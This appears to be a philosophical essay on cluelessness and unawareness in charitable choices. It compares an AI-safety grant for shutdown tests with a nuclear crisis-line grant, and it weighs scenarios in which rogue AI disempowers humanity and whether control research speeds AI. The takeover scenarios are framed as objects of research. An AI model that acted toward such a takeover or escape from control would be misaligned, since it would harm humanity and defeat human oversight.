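One traditional answer is that effects fade with time. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity an act affects grows from one generation to the next. Another answer is that the good and bad effects will roughly cancel, but random effects tend not to. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, independently of the others. The sum of those later effects is on average about 80 away from zero, and the chance that they cancel exactly is under 1%. The act therefore has only about a 50.4% chance of turning out better than doing nothing. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will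 in fact turn out better.

### When unknown effects cancel in expectation

The donor, however, is choosing by expected value. Each later effect in the example has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0, so all 10,000 together add nothing and the act's expected value is still 1. Greaves calls cases like this simple. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. An essay with the same title as Lenman's, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, likewise argues that high stakes we cannot see do not change ordinary expected-value verdicts.

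Lenman rejects this reply because it depends on the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities when the evidence favors none of them. Greaves agrees that the principle leads to contradictions if people apply it without limits. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single color might give red a credence of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or a much smaller credence, because there are many colors. But a patient who rejected every form of indifference would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice on a test result, because statisticians often interpret medical trials by starting from a "flat" distribution that favors no hypothesis.

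Greaves seems right about this, so most of Lenman's worry does not apply to the donor's problem. Either grant will change who is born in the next century, but we have no reason to think that the people who exist because of grant A will be worse than those who exist because of grant N.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves finds a harder problem in cases she calls complex. A choice between two acts is complex when:

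- there is some reason to think that the first act's unforeseen consequences would tend to be substantially better
- there is also some reason to think that the second act's would
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments rest on different kinds of evidence, so they don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do. Inconclusive arguments for and against a claim don't justify a credence of exactly one half in it.

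The difference between simple and complex cases may be only one of degree. People who see someone help the old lady might become a little kinder, and some of them might give to charities that change the size of a population. Seeing kindness seems much less likely to make them equally unkind. So even this case involves some specific reasons, however weak. A donor therefore has to ask how strong the reasons about each grant are, because classifying the choice as simple or complex won't settle it.

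Greaves is unsure how much complex cases should trouble anyone. Going to war, having children and giving up caffeine all share this structure, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralyzed. She also doubts that maximality explains the discomfort that donors feel. (She calls maximality the "liberal criterion", while Mogensen's "liberal rule" is E-admissibility.) Maximality permits both acts. But Buridan's ass, which proverbially starved between two equal piles of hay, was also permitted to choose either pile, and we would tell it to pick one. Greaves prefers a rule under which it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible.

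The small-improvement test weakens that objection to maximality, because a slight improvement to the malaria charity would not settle the donor's choice the way a little extra hay would settle the ass's.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen combines complex cluelessness with maximality. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The argument has three steps:

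1. On any reasonable probability function, long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and equivocal that a rational person's representor includes at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
3. Maximality supports a preference only if every function agrees, so someone who cares only about the impartial good, and who has this evidence, need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

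Such a person need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

For the first step, Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies a future of at least 10 quadrillion lives. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell put the average cost of saving a young child's life with nets at about $4,480, so $10 million would save about 2,230 children. If the nets also raised the probability of extinction by 1 in 4.5 trillion, the expected loss of life would cancel the benefit.

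The second step relies on conflicting evidence about population. When more children survive, the population grows, but parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer. Some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved, and others find that it offsets them only partly. A larger population puts more strain on the environment, but it also tends to produce more inventions. Mogensen thinks both effects would change the risk of extinction at least slightly, and nobody knows in which direction.

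Mogensen admits he cannot prove that a representor must be wide enough for the second step. He writes that the argument "rests in large part on an appeal to intuition", but he thinks the intuition is strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who denies it.

That is a weak basis for such a large conclusion, and people who reject it can appeal to a strong intuition of their own. If nobody can say whether preventing malaria does good overall, then it is also unclear whether a charity that spread malaria would do harm. Many people would rather give up a premise than accept that. The usual reply is that beliefs about consequences should follow the evidence, even when the result is unwelcome. Mogensen himself is inclined to believe the standard rankings of charities, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them, gives the long run its full weight and doesn't understate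 the uncertainty.

E-admissibility might preserve part of the usual ranking when there are more than two charities. On a function where nets do harm by increasing the population, paying for family planning would presumably do more good than granting a wish. If at least one charity beats Make-A-Wish on each function, even if it is not the same charity each time, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish. Mogensen raises this possibility but is not sure that such alternatives exist, because family planning programs also have uncertain side effects.

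The argument has held up well among the philosophers closest to it. Mogensen helped judge the forum competition that Thornley won. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the competition drew 76 essays, and the judges chose not to award a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open.

### Work on extinction risk

Donors who care about the long run often fund work on extinction risk because it aims at the long run directly, but Mogensen doubts that this solves the problem. There is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and none is likely to appear, because the results unfold over periods too long to observe. Donors therefore have to rely on conjecture, which has a poor record where people can check it. Mogensen calls for more study but expects that maximality will not make work on extinction risk obligatory.

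The grants differ from the nets in scale, though. One unit in case 1, a hundred-millionth of *V*, is worth 100 million lives on Bostrom's figure. The 2,230 children the nets save are therefore worth about 0.00002 units, while grant A is worth at least 10. A side effect would have to be about 450,000 times as large to cancel grant A's benefit as to cancel the benefit of the nets. Mogensen's conclusion about the nets therefore doesn't automatically apply to these grants, and the donor has to look at the side effects they might really have.

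### Safety work that speeds up AI

The most serious worry about grant A is that safety research may bring dangerous AI sooner. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until advanced AI arrives. When researchers get better at making AI do what people want, companies quickly use the improvement to sell products and build tools for their own developers. Research on how models work internally also helps developers build the next ones faster. Nielsen (2025) similarly argues in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intended alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

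Safety work may also make companies more willing to release a dangerous system. *When is AI safety research harmful* notes that a cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies would not be profitable, so companies already have a reason to hold back products that are visibly unsafe. If AI skills improve in sudden jumps, a little safety work might make systems look safe until a jump makes them dangerous. Grant A's shutdown tests could have this effect if a developer released a model early because it had passed them.

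On the other side, *Safety isn't safety without a social model* points out that an earlier arrival could be safer, because a long wait would let computing hardware accumulate, and a newly invented AI could then use all of it at once. So this is a complex case in Greaves's sense.

People close to the field disagree widely about how large such effects are. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew out of safety research, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. One of its developers guesses that their several years of work on it and on early language models brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. A critic credits the method with most of ChatGPT's success, and thinks that success advanced AI capabilities as much as around $10 billion of extra investment would have.

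Even the low estimate is very large in the donor's units. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of delay would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, because people would have longer to prepare. One percentage point is a million units, so bringing AI forward by a day would do about 2,700 units of harm. Bringing it forward by five minutes would do about 10 units of harm, which equals the whole value of grant A at the low end of case 1.

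Only grant A has this side effect, so it doesn't cancel out when the two grants are compared. To avoid counting it twice, the donor should use the 10 parts per million in case 1 only for what the tests achieve by their intended route. Grant A may also lower nuclear risk. In the earlier example where AI accounted for 0.2 percentage points of nuclear risk, removing 10 parts per million of that share would add 2 units.

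### What else a nuclear grant changes

Fear of nuclear war may discourage countries from fighting conventional wars. If so, reducing nuclear arsenals could make conventional war more likely. This concern doesn't apply to grant A, and it applies only weakly to grant N, which would pay for crisis lines and would not remove any weapons. Grant N might still make conventional war more likely if leaders who trusted the lines took more risks in a confrontation.

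Grant N's effect on wars that humanity survives matters more, and the value of that effect depends on how well humanity would recover. The forum forecaster who put the extinction risk at 6 in a trillion per year thinks a full recovery would be extremely likely even after a global collapse. A critic of that estimate replied that the recovered world might be worse, because liberal democracy and international cooperation arose partly by luck and might not return.

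We can put rough numbers on this disagreement by using the superforecasters' estimate of a 4% chance of a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If grant N removes 10 parts per million of that risk, and each such war would reduce the future's value by 10% even after recovery, the grant gains 4 units. If the loss is 12.5%, it gains 5 units, enough to erase grant A's smallest lead in case 1. If the recovered world would be as good as ours, the grant gains nothing.

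If such a war also delayed AI by ten years, and each year of delay lowered AI risk by one percentage point as before, preventing the war would lower grant N's value by 4 units. This exactly offsets the gain from avoiding a 10% loss only because of the numbers we picked. The two effects depend on different facts, and the donor has no reason to expect them to balance.

### What the two grants have in common

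The grants share one large uncertainty, which is how good the future they save would be. As before, the size of *V* does not affect the donor's comparison of the direct effects.

When the side effects are in lives, their size in units depends on how many lives a unit is worth. For a donor who counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, one unit is worth 80 lives. Removing 10 parts per million of a 4% chance of a war that kills 800 million people saves 320 lives in expectation, or 4 units for that donor. On Bostrom's figure, the same 320 lives are worth about 0.000003 units. Grant A would also save lives in smaller AI disasters. With the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI, it would save about 170 lives, or 2 units for the donor who counts only living people. Counting the lives saved in these smaller catastrophes therefore narrows grant A's lead by about 2 units for that donor and by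 almost nothing for one who accepts Bostrom's figure.

The sign of *V* also matters. *Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* argues that a surviving humanity might spread factory farming to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds, and it considers a 10% chance that people will not overcome such practices. If there is a 90% chance of a good future worth 1, the average is negative only if the bad future is worth less than −9.

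On a probability function where that average is negative, both grants are worse than doing nothing, and grant A is worse than grant N because it is better at preserving the future. A donor whose representor includes one such function can't rank grant A above grant N, even in case 1 before adding side effects. Most donors to this kind of work presumably believe that the future is worth saving, but ranking grant A above grant N requires the average to be positive on every function in their representor.

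The other remaining catastrophes are easier to handle. Preventing an AI catastrophe achieves little if a nuclear war then ends civilization anyway, and the same is true in reverse. If the two risks are independent, then on the function where AI risk is 1% and nuclear risk is 0.5%, grant A's value falls from 10 units to 9.95 and grant N's from 5 to 4.95. The lead is still 5 units, because the two corrections are always the same size when the grants remove equal fractions of their risks. A third danger, such as an engineered pandemic, scales both grants' values down by the same proportion, so grant A stays ahead. If that danger had a 10% chance of ending civilization, the lead would fall to 4.5 units.

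### How much the ranking can bear

In case 1, grant A leads by between 5 and 199.5 units. Each grant could also have side effects that add or subtract value up to some limit. If the two grants' side effects are independent, the representor includes a function on which grant A's are as bad as possible and grant N's are as good as possible, so grant A's smallest lead falls by twice the limit.

| Limit on each grant's side effects (units) | Smallest lead for A | Largest lead for A | Result |
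|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 199.5 | A ranks higher |
| 2 | 1 | 203.5 | A ranks higher |
| 2.5 | 0 | 204.5 | Neither ranks higher |
| 10 | −15 | 219.5 | Neither ranks higher |

These limits apply to expected values. Like any act, a grant may set off events worth millions of units, but if those events are equally likely to be good or bad, they add nothing to the grant's expected value on any function. The limits therefore need to cover only side effects that the donor has a specific reason to expect.

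With a limit of 10 units, grant A is behind by 15 on the worst function, so it no longer ranks higher. It ranks higher only if the limit for each grant is below 2.5 units. That means the side effects of $10 million must do less good or harm than a 1 in 40 million change in the chance of an existential catastrophe.

The donor can relax this requirement in several ways. Any side effects the grants share cancel out. For example, if 8 of the 10 units come from something that affects both grants equally, only 2 units are independent, and grant A still leads by at least 1. Better evidence about AI would also help. If it raised the lowest credence in an AI catastrophe from 1% to above 2.5%, grant A would be worth more than 25 units on every function and would stay ahead even with side effects of 10 units on each side. A donor might also argue that a grant's side effects are limited to some fraction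 of its intended effect. Grant A then stays ahead if that fraction is below one third, because at one third both grants could be worth 6.67 units (10 minus a third of 10, and 5 plus a third of 5).

One might try to justify a limit of 2.5 units by comparing the grant with the world economy. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a $10 million grant is less than a ten-millionth of one year's output. Even if everything that people paid for this year changed the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, an average $10 million of that spending would account for less than 2 units.

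But grant A differs from average spending. Its intended effect is at least 10 units, and a donor funds it because a few AI companies have an unusual influence on the future. That influence would also magnify the grant's unintended effects. If the donor thinks $10 million can do five times as much good as average spending, it would be odd to deny that it could do twice as much harm.

Evidence from earlier grants could narrow some of the ranges. The donor could find out whether companies that ran shutdown tests released their models sooner or later than they had planned. But on the illustrative figure of one percentage point per year, a limit of 2.5 units means grant A must not bring AI forward by more than about 80 seconds, which is too small a change for anyone to measure. The donor can't assume the effect averages zero either, because there are real arguments that safety work speeds AI up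 and that this could be good or bad.

So the limit looks indefensible for grant A, and so does the ranking in case 1, which depends on it. A donor could still recover the ranking by showing that AI risk is well above 1% on every reasonable function, or that the tests do far more good than 10 parts per million. Either finding would have to leave a margin for consequences that nobody has thought of.

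## Effects that nobody has thought of

A donor could list every side effect of grant A that anyone has ever suggested and still miss the most important one. For example, someone who had never heard that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) might escape human control could reason soundly from what they knew and want to build it as fast as possible to help prevent pandemics and wars.

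Philosophers call it unawareness when people haven't thought of some possible outcomes, or have thought of them too roughly to judge their value. DiGiovanni (2025) concludes in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that, because of unawareness, nobody can justify ranking one act above another by their total consequences.

### The three premises

DiGiovanni's summary of June 2026 restates the argument with three premises:

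1. Normative: preferring act X to act Y for its consequences is justified only if we expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences of both, would give X the higher expected value.
2. Conceptual: if we understand those consequences too coarsely, we have no grounds for expecting the idealized self to put X above Y, below it or exactly level with it.
3. Empirical: because of unawareness, our understanding of any two acts is that coarse.

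It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds, meaning grounds that count everyone's welfare, however distant.

The first premise doesn't require anyone to know what the idealized self would conclude. A person with exactly as much reason to think the answer is +10 as −10, and likewise for every other number and its negative, should expect zero. DiGiovanni argues that we are not in that position, because we have some information about the outcomes we can't picture in detail, it points both ways, and we don't know how to weigh it.

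The premise rules out relying on a rule of thumb alone. A donor who funds grant N because preventing wars is usually wise has to explain why that rule would hold for total consequences and not only for the near-term ones people have observed. But the conclusion doesn't rule out other motives, and a person who has no idea which act is best for the universe can still act from honesty, compassion or loyalty.

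### How an expected value becomes an interval

With ordinary uncertainty, a person can value each possible outcome, so the trade-offs are clear. Suppose act Y saves two more lives than act X in one possible world, and X saves one more life than Y in another that is three times as likely. X is better because 3 × 1 is more than 1 × 2.

That sum needs a value for each world, but donors think in much rougher categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", where "misaligned" means having goals people did not intend. This category includes worlds where the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and worlds where it leaves humanity 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni splits each category into sub-cases like these, gives each sub-case a value, and lets the weights on them vary. One probability distribution might put 80% on the paperclips and 20% on the shared universe, and another might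 do the reverse. If, for illustration, the paperclip world is worth 0 and the shared universe is worth 10, the category's expected value ranges from 2 to 8. So even a donor who knew the exact chance of an AI takeover would have only a range for how good or bad the takeover would be.

Anything that fits none of the categories goes into a "catch-all", which also gets a range. Each distribution gives an act one expected value, and these values form an interval. DiGiovanni then compares acts using the same test as maximality.

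We can compare two quantities even when we have only an interval for each. For example, we can tell that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing either height. The argument works only if the intervals are very wide, and DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect that.

One reason concerns the catch-all, which covers the considerations still undiscovered. Suppose a donor campaigns for the welfare of AI systems and then learns that such campaigns could help a hostile AI win people's sympathy. Whether this should make the donor more pessimistic about the catch-all, and by how much, depends on why people notice some considerations before others. People who like to act may notice reasons for acting, others may be quick to see dangers, and all of them depend on what they have read and whom they know. Nobody knows how to correct for these influences.

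The other reason is that finer categories help only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, far more than anyone can think through, and each category still contains futures of very different value.

### An altruist considers AI control

The series opens with a story about someone who wants to increase welfare across the universe and is considering work on AI control, which means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are bad. Stopping AI from permanently disempowering humanity seems obviously good.

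The altruist then begins to have doubts. If humans keep control, they may spread through space, but some human motives are frightening, and humans may be worse than AI systems at reflecting on their values or cooperating with others. The altruist guesses that these considerations cancel out, but notices that the guess is arbitrary. Control research could also speed up AI, make companies complacent, or attract people who would have done more good on another project. It could intensify a race between countries that ends in a war with new weapons of mass destruction. If that war kept Earth's civilization from spreading, alien civilizations might settle the same region of space, which could be better or worse.

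The last, stranger doubts are that the altruist's choice may be correlated with those of similar minds in distant parts of the universe, whose decisions would then matter too, and that the world may be a simulation. By the end, the altruist has no idea whether the work is good.

DiGiovanni says that this story alone doesn't establish the conclusion. It does show how many separate judgments go into the claim that AI safety work does good. The possible war also matters to our donor, because grant A would then increase the risk that grant N is meant to reduce.

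### Four futures for an AI safety project

In the third essay, DiGiovanni models the story by assuming that civilization may soon settle into one of four kinds of future that it can't later leave. In "Rogue", AI systems that have disempowered humanity spread into space. In "Benevolent" and "Malevolent", relatively good or relatively bad human values prevail. "Other" covers the remaining possibilities. The project's value is the sum, over the four futures, of each future's value times the change the project makes to its probability.

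| Future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni picks three pairs of cases from these ranges. Each cell below shows a change in percentage points times a value, so the totals are in hundredths of a unit of value.

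| Case | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −2 × 0.7 | +1 × 2 | +0.1 × −0.2 | +0.9 × 0 | +0.58 |
| 1b | −2 × 0.7 | +1 × 0.2 | +0.1 × −0.2 | +0.9 × 0 | −1.22 |
| 2a | −0.5 × 0 | +1 × 0.6 | +0.5 × −0.1 | −1 × 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 2b | +0.5 × 0 | +1 × 0.6 | +0.5 × −0.1 | −2 × 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 3a | −0.2 × 0.1 | +0.2 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.10 |
| 3b | −0.2 × 0.1 | +0.04 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | +0.16 × −0.2 | −0.03 |

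In the first pair of cases, the project makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely, and the cases differ only in how good a benevolent human future would be. The project does good if that future is worth more than 1.42. That threshold is about twice the value of the Rogue future because only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent. In the second pair, the project lowers the chance of a takeover in one case and raises it in the other.

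The third pair is the most troubling for someone who trusts control research, because the research works as intended in both cases. In 3a all of the shifted probability goes to Benevolent, while in 3b four fifths of it goes to Other, which is slightly worse than Rogue. With these values, the project does good only if more than 37.5% of it goes to Benevolent.

DiGiovanni says the numbers are made up and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. This is only partly convincing, because wide ranges need support as much as narrow ones do. The model proves that the sign is indeterminate if the ranges are right. A donor who sees no serious case that control research makes a takeover a full percentage point more likely can exclude that possibility. Excluding every version of the third pair is harder, because the donor would have to argue that the futures in Other are no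 worse than an AI takeover, or that little of the probability goes to them.

Grant A would change these probabilities by at most one ten-thousandth as much as case 1a does. Its small size doesn't prevent unforeseen effects from reversing the sign of the total, because dividing every change by the same number leaves that sign the same.

DiGiovanni intends the model partly as a response to Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote that no reasonable representor includes a probability function on which AI safety work saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

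### Whether nuclear work fares better

DiGiovanni accepts that people can make some decisions, such as whether to eat a sandwich, without worrying about unawareness. A deep understanding of the mechanisms involved and repeated success in similar cases justify trusting such a judgment. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and governments have managed many crises in that time, so grant N might seem to meet these conditions better than grant A.

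Grant N's mechanism looks somewhat stronger. A crisis line lets leaders check whether an alarming report is true before they act on it, and it's easy to see how that could prevent a war. Tests of whether an AI model tries to avoid shutdown work by influencing companies' decisions, and the systems they concern may soon be out of date. According to the third essay, an intervention needs a target worth changing, and it has to change that target in the right direction without doing worse damage elsewhere. Grant N looks stronger on the second requirement, because a crisis line can't speed up AI research in the way that safety work can.

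No nuclear war has occurred since Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, but one history can't show how much the line contributed to that. It also provides no evidence about how crisis lines will affect the next thousand years.

Jim Buhler wrote a short story about this problem for the forum's August 2026 competition. Passengers ride a train toward "Arbitraryland", where people's beliefs about the overall good are no better justified than the opposite beliefs. The first stop is refusing to press a button that is certain to end humanity. Later stops include preventing an American president from launching a first strike on Russia and, further on, trying to persuade the US government to take nuclear risk more seriously. One passenger always gets off before the government stop, which is the first to resemble a decision someone might really face.

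Her main reason is that people who survived a nuclear war might be much better at avoiding the next one, just as putting out every small forest fire can make later fires worse. Rivals might also read new American efforts against proliferation as preparation for an attack, and attention to nuclear risk might reduce attention to AI risk. Buhler doesn't claim to know where the border lies. The story is useful because it requires readers to identify which added complication first makes the answer unclear.

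The value of grant N also depends on how AI turns out. In DiGiovanni's model a nuclear catastrophe belongs to Other, so preventing one moves probability from Other to the remaining three futures. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe has roughly the same value as Other as a whole. With the values in case 1a, preventing it does good in almost any mixture of those three futures. With the values in cases 2a and 2b, Other is worth 0.5 and Benevolent only 0.6, so preventing it does good only if benevolent humans prevail in more than 83% of the futures that replace it. A donor who can't value the AI futures precisely therefore can't value grant N precisely either.

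Even if grant N were clearly better than doing nothing, that would not rank it above grant A. Suppose grant N were worth between 1 and 5 units on every function, and grant A between −20 and 200. Grant N would then be better than doing nothing and grant A would not, yet the two grants would be incomparable. DiGiovanni makes this point in general form, and it counts against the common practice of looking for robustly positive projects and ranking them above the rest.

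### The August 2026 competition

The competition that Thornley won was about this argument. Tremlett and Aldred invited critiques in June (*Announcing*, 2026), offering $7,000 in ordinary prizes and a larger prize for an original solution or a decisive objection. Nobody won the larger prize. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that there were 76 entries and that, besides Thornley, the judges gave prizes for one essay on graded preferences and one on bracketing, which means deciding by the consequences one is not clueless about. Seven more essays made the shortlist.

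The judges were DiGiovanni; Jesse Clifton, who had collaborated on related work; and Andreas Mogensen, who had no part in the series. A reader objected that an author was judging critiques of their own argument. The organizers agreed that this was not ideal and said they had tried to recruit other experts. So for an outsider, the fact that the prize was not awarded is only modest evidence that the argument is sound. The essays and the forum discussions around them are more useful, because several attack the empirical premise directly.

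### Whether unknown effects cancel

The simplest objection is that unknown effects should count for nothing if we have no idea whether they are good or bad overall. This worked for Greaves's simple cases, such as the distant descendants of people delayed on a street corner. DiGiovanni replies that it can't hold in every case. Even if the unknown effects of AI welfare campaigns had been exactly balanced yesterday, discovering a new danger today would give us some evidence about what we haven't yet found. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that evidence gave equally strong reasons for more pessimism and for more optimism.

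In *AMA*, a question session the forum held in July 2026, a user posted a sharper version of the objection on behalf of the AI model Claude. In Joyce's urn, every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias, so we can have a precise credence of one half that a coin drawn from it will land heads, even though we don't know that coin's bias. The user asked why the catch-all should be treated differently, since any reason to think it lopsided would have to be something people had already thought of and could weigh separately. DiGiovanni answered that someone can have general reasons to expect an imbalance, such as biases in what people notice, without being aware of any particular item on either side.

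That answer rebuts the claim of exact cancellation, but the donor only needs the imbalance to be too small to matter. The follow-up question, which seems the right one, was whether the biases justify an unlimited spread or one limited by how much they could plausibly matter. In case 1 of the donor's comparison, grant A keeps its lead if each grant's independent side effects, including unknown ones, stay below 2.5 units. The general argument doesn't show whether they do, and it is the donor who needs such a limit to rank the grants.

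### How often a new idea reverses the verdict

DiGiovanni thinks the history of altruism suggests that the considerations people have found so far are not a fair sample of those they haven't. Early warnings about AI may have helped to inspire the companies now building it. Faster technological progress long seemed good for people, but it looks worse if its main effect is to leave less time for making AI safe. Persuading people to eat less beef seemed good for animals until advocates considered that many people would switch to chicken or fish, and that it takes many more of these smaller animals to produce the same amount of food.

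Ben West disputed this record in the *AMA*. He asked for the clearest case in which a new consideration had reversed a confident verdict, and he didn't find these examples convincing. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named the danger of drawing attention to a risk, and in 2015 someone told West that a leading AI safety group was doing harm for this reason. A 2007 essay had already discussed the switch to smaller animals. West thought people knew about these dangers but misjudged their size. He said conversations at the community's conferences now sound like more precise versions of those in 2016, and he doesn't see a series of ideas that nobody had anticipated.

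DiGiovanni replied that people who know of a danger only vaguely, without seeing how it could happen, are still unaware in the relevant sense. That definition is fair, but it weakens the historical evidence, because almost any misjudged risk could then count as unawareness. Older examples may be better. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval altruists who, thinking of the distant future, would have spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. Another participant in the session mentioned the alchemists who looked for eternal life and found gunpowder.

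West's shortlisted essay treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. Let *v* be the current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and let *R* be the expected total of the squared changes that further thought will make to it. If we can't predict the direction of those changes, a standard inequality limits the chance that unlimited reflection would reverse the ranking:

chance of reversal ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*² / *R*).

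With a lead of 5 units, the chance is at most one half if *R* is 25, and at most 1 in 26, or about 4%, if *R* is 1. West proposes estimating *R* from how much past reflection has changed the estimate, assuming that people tend to find the largest considerations early. The chess program Stockfish similarly searches for longer if its preferred move has recently changed.

A chess program is given all the rules and the result of every game, but donors never get either. The assumption about direction is a bigger problem, because a person whose expected future estimate equals the present one already has a single expected value, which is what DiGiovanni denies. West's formula can help someone who accepts precise expected values decide when to stop thinking, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects them. West also says that a best guess about the long-run future may still be quite bad.

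### Weak evidence and simple rules

Some critics argue that we should follow our judgment as long as it is slightly better than a coin toss. Skilled forecasters beat chance on complicated political questions without tracing every cause. Michael Dickens thinks accuracy falls gradually as we move from predicting dice to geopolitics to the far future, but never disappears entirely.

DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. But forecasters mostly face new versions of familiar events, and they find out whether they were right. No one has scored a prediction about total welfare across the universe, so the claim to be slightly better than chance is a guess. Even being right about the sign slightly more than half the time wouldn't guarantee an average gain, since a person who is right 51% of the time, gaining 1 unit when right and losing 2 when wrong, loses 0.47 units on average.

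A weak signal also can't settle the choice between incomparable options. In case 2 of the donor's comparison, grant A's lead over grant N ranges from −9 to 199.75 units. A hunch worth 1 unit in favor of grant A shifts that range to between −8 and 200.75, and the grants are still incomparable.

A related proposal is to trust simple arguments. Each extra step is another chance to be wrong, so the most direct effects should dominate. DiGiovanni answers that indirect effects may each be unlikely, but there may be very many of them. Suppose each further step halves our credence in an effect. If every effect leads to three others of similar size, their combined weight grows by half at each step. If it leads to only one, the weight shrinks by half. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a grant, and effects in opposite directions would only partly offset each other.

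In a shortlisted essay, Toby Crisford defends simplicity in another way, proposing that we assume two acts rarely differ in value by more than a single person's life could contain, unless robust evidence shows otherwise. Measured benefits, such as children saved by mosquito nets, then count in full, while speculative arguments about vast effects hardly matter. Crisford admits that the reasons for this assumption are partly pragmatic.

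This might restore the usual ranking of malaria charities, but it does little to help our donor choose between grants A and N. Their direct benefits are also small changes in the chance of a vast catastrophe, estimated from uncertain inputs. A rule that excludes the unknown side effects for these reasons would also exclude most of the case for either grant.

Marc Moffett argues that some kinds of act have features that help their benefits last. Education, for example, makes further learning easier and helps people notice mistakes. Harm should also fade faster than benefit, because people have strong reasons to prevent disasters and none to prevent good outcomes. This is a promising argument for work that keeps institutions intact, perhaps including crisis lines. But it assumes that people will stay in charge and be able to correct their mistakes, which would be in doubt if AI took over.

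### Sandwiches, vacations and other ordinary choices

Dickens argues that if unawareness undermines judgments about the far future, it must also undermine judgments about everyday choices, such as whether to eat a sandwich. A person may understand sandwiches well, but unawareness concerns whatever lies outside that understanding, so nobody can show that it is smaller for sandwiches than for the far future. We eat sandwiches anyway, and Dickens thinks we may likewise act on our best guess about the future. He adds that mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it.

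DiGiovanni draws the line at verdicts that depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The sandwich is safe under any sensible way of filling them in, and billions of lunches support this. Mathematicians' hunches have similar support, because proofs eventually confirm or refute many of them. The reply works for the immediate effects of lunch but not for the total effects, and DiGiovanni accepts the consequence.

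In the EA Forum's discussion thread, one participant compared giving 10% of a comfortable income to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty, with spending it on a vacation. To this participant, the ways the gift might do more harm than good seemed too far-fetched to include in any reasonable representor. Buhler answered that the recipients might eat more farmed animals, and that a larger population might slightly speed up progress, including in AI. The participant still denied that any plausible probability function gave such effects enough weight. The exchange ended without either of them giving a rule for deciding which functions are plausible.

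Someone else asked DiGiovanni whether he could justifiably say that any act in his own life had better total consequences than another, and he thought not. His only exception was an imagined person in a sealed box, whose acts have no effects outside it. Most people would doubt the premise before they accepted this conclusion. DiGiovanni's defense is that we can prefer kindness to cruelty for reasons other than total consequences, and that our strong intuition in such cases comes from those other reasons. This is plausible for cruelty, but it helps less with a choice between two respectable grants, whose appeal lies mostly in their consequences.

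### How bad an AI takeover would be

The donor can reject the claim about every pair of acts and still have trouble ranking these two grants. The argument is strongest where a choice depends on the value of an outcome that nobody can picture, and the outcome that matters most to this ranking is a world run by AI.

In the donor's model, both catastrophes cause the same loss, *V*, but for an impartial donor the losses may differ. If AI systems have experiences that matter, a future under their control might still contain much value. Let *x* be the value of that future as a share of a good human future's value, and suppose a nuclear catastrophe leaves nothing of value. The loss from an AI catastrophe is then only 1 − *x* times the loss from a nuclear one.

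In case 1, where both grants remove the same fraction of their risks, grant A is better on a function only if

*p*(A) / *p*(N) > 1 / (1 − *x*).

The lowest ratio of the two probabilities in the donor's set is 2, and at that ratio grant A keeps its lead only if *x* is below 0.5. If the lowest ratio were 5, as in the superforecasters' medians, *x* could be anything below 0.8. But if *x* is 1 or more, preventing the takeover gains nothing, and no ratio is high enough to keep grant A ahead. Under DiGiovanni's ranges, *x* can be anywhere from 0 to 5, since the Rogue future is worth between 0 and 1 and the Benevolent one between 0.2 and 2.

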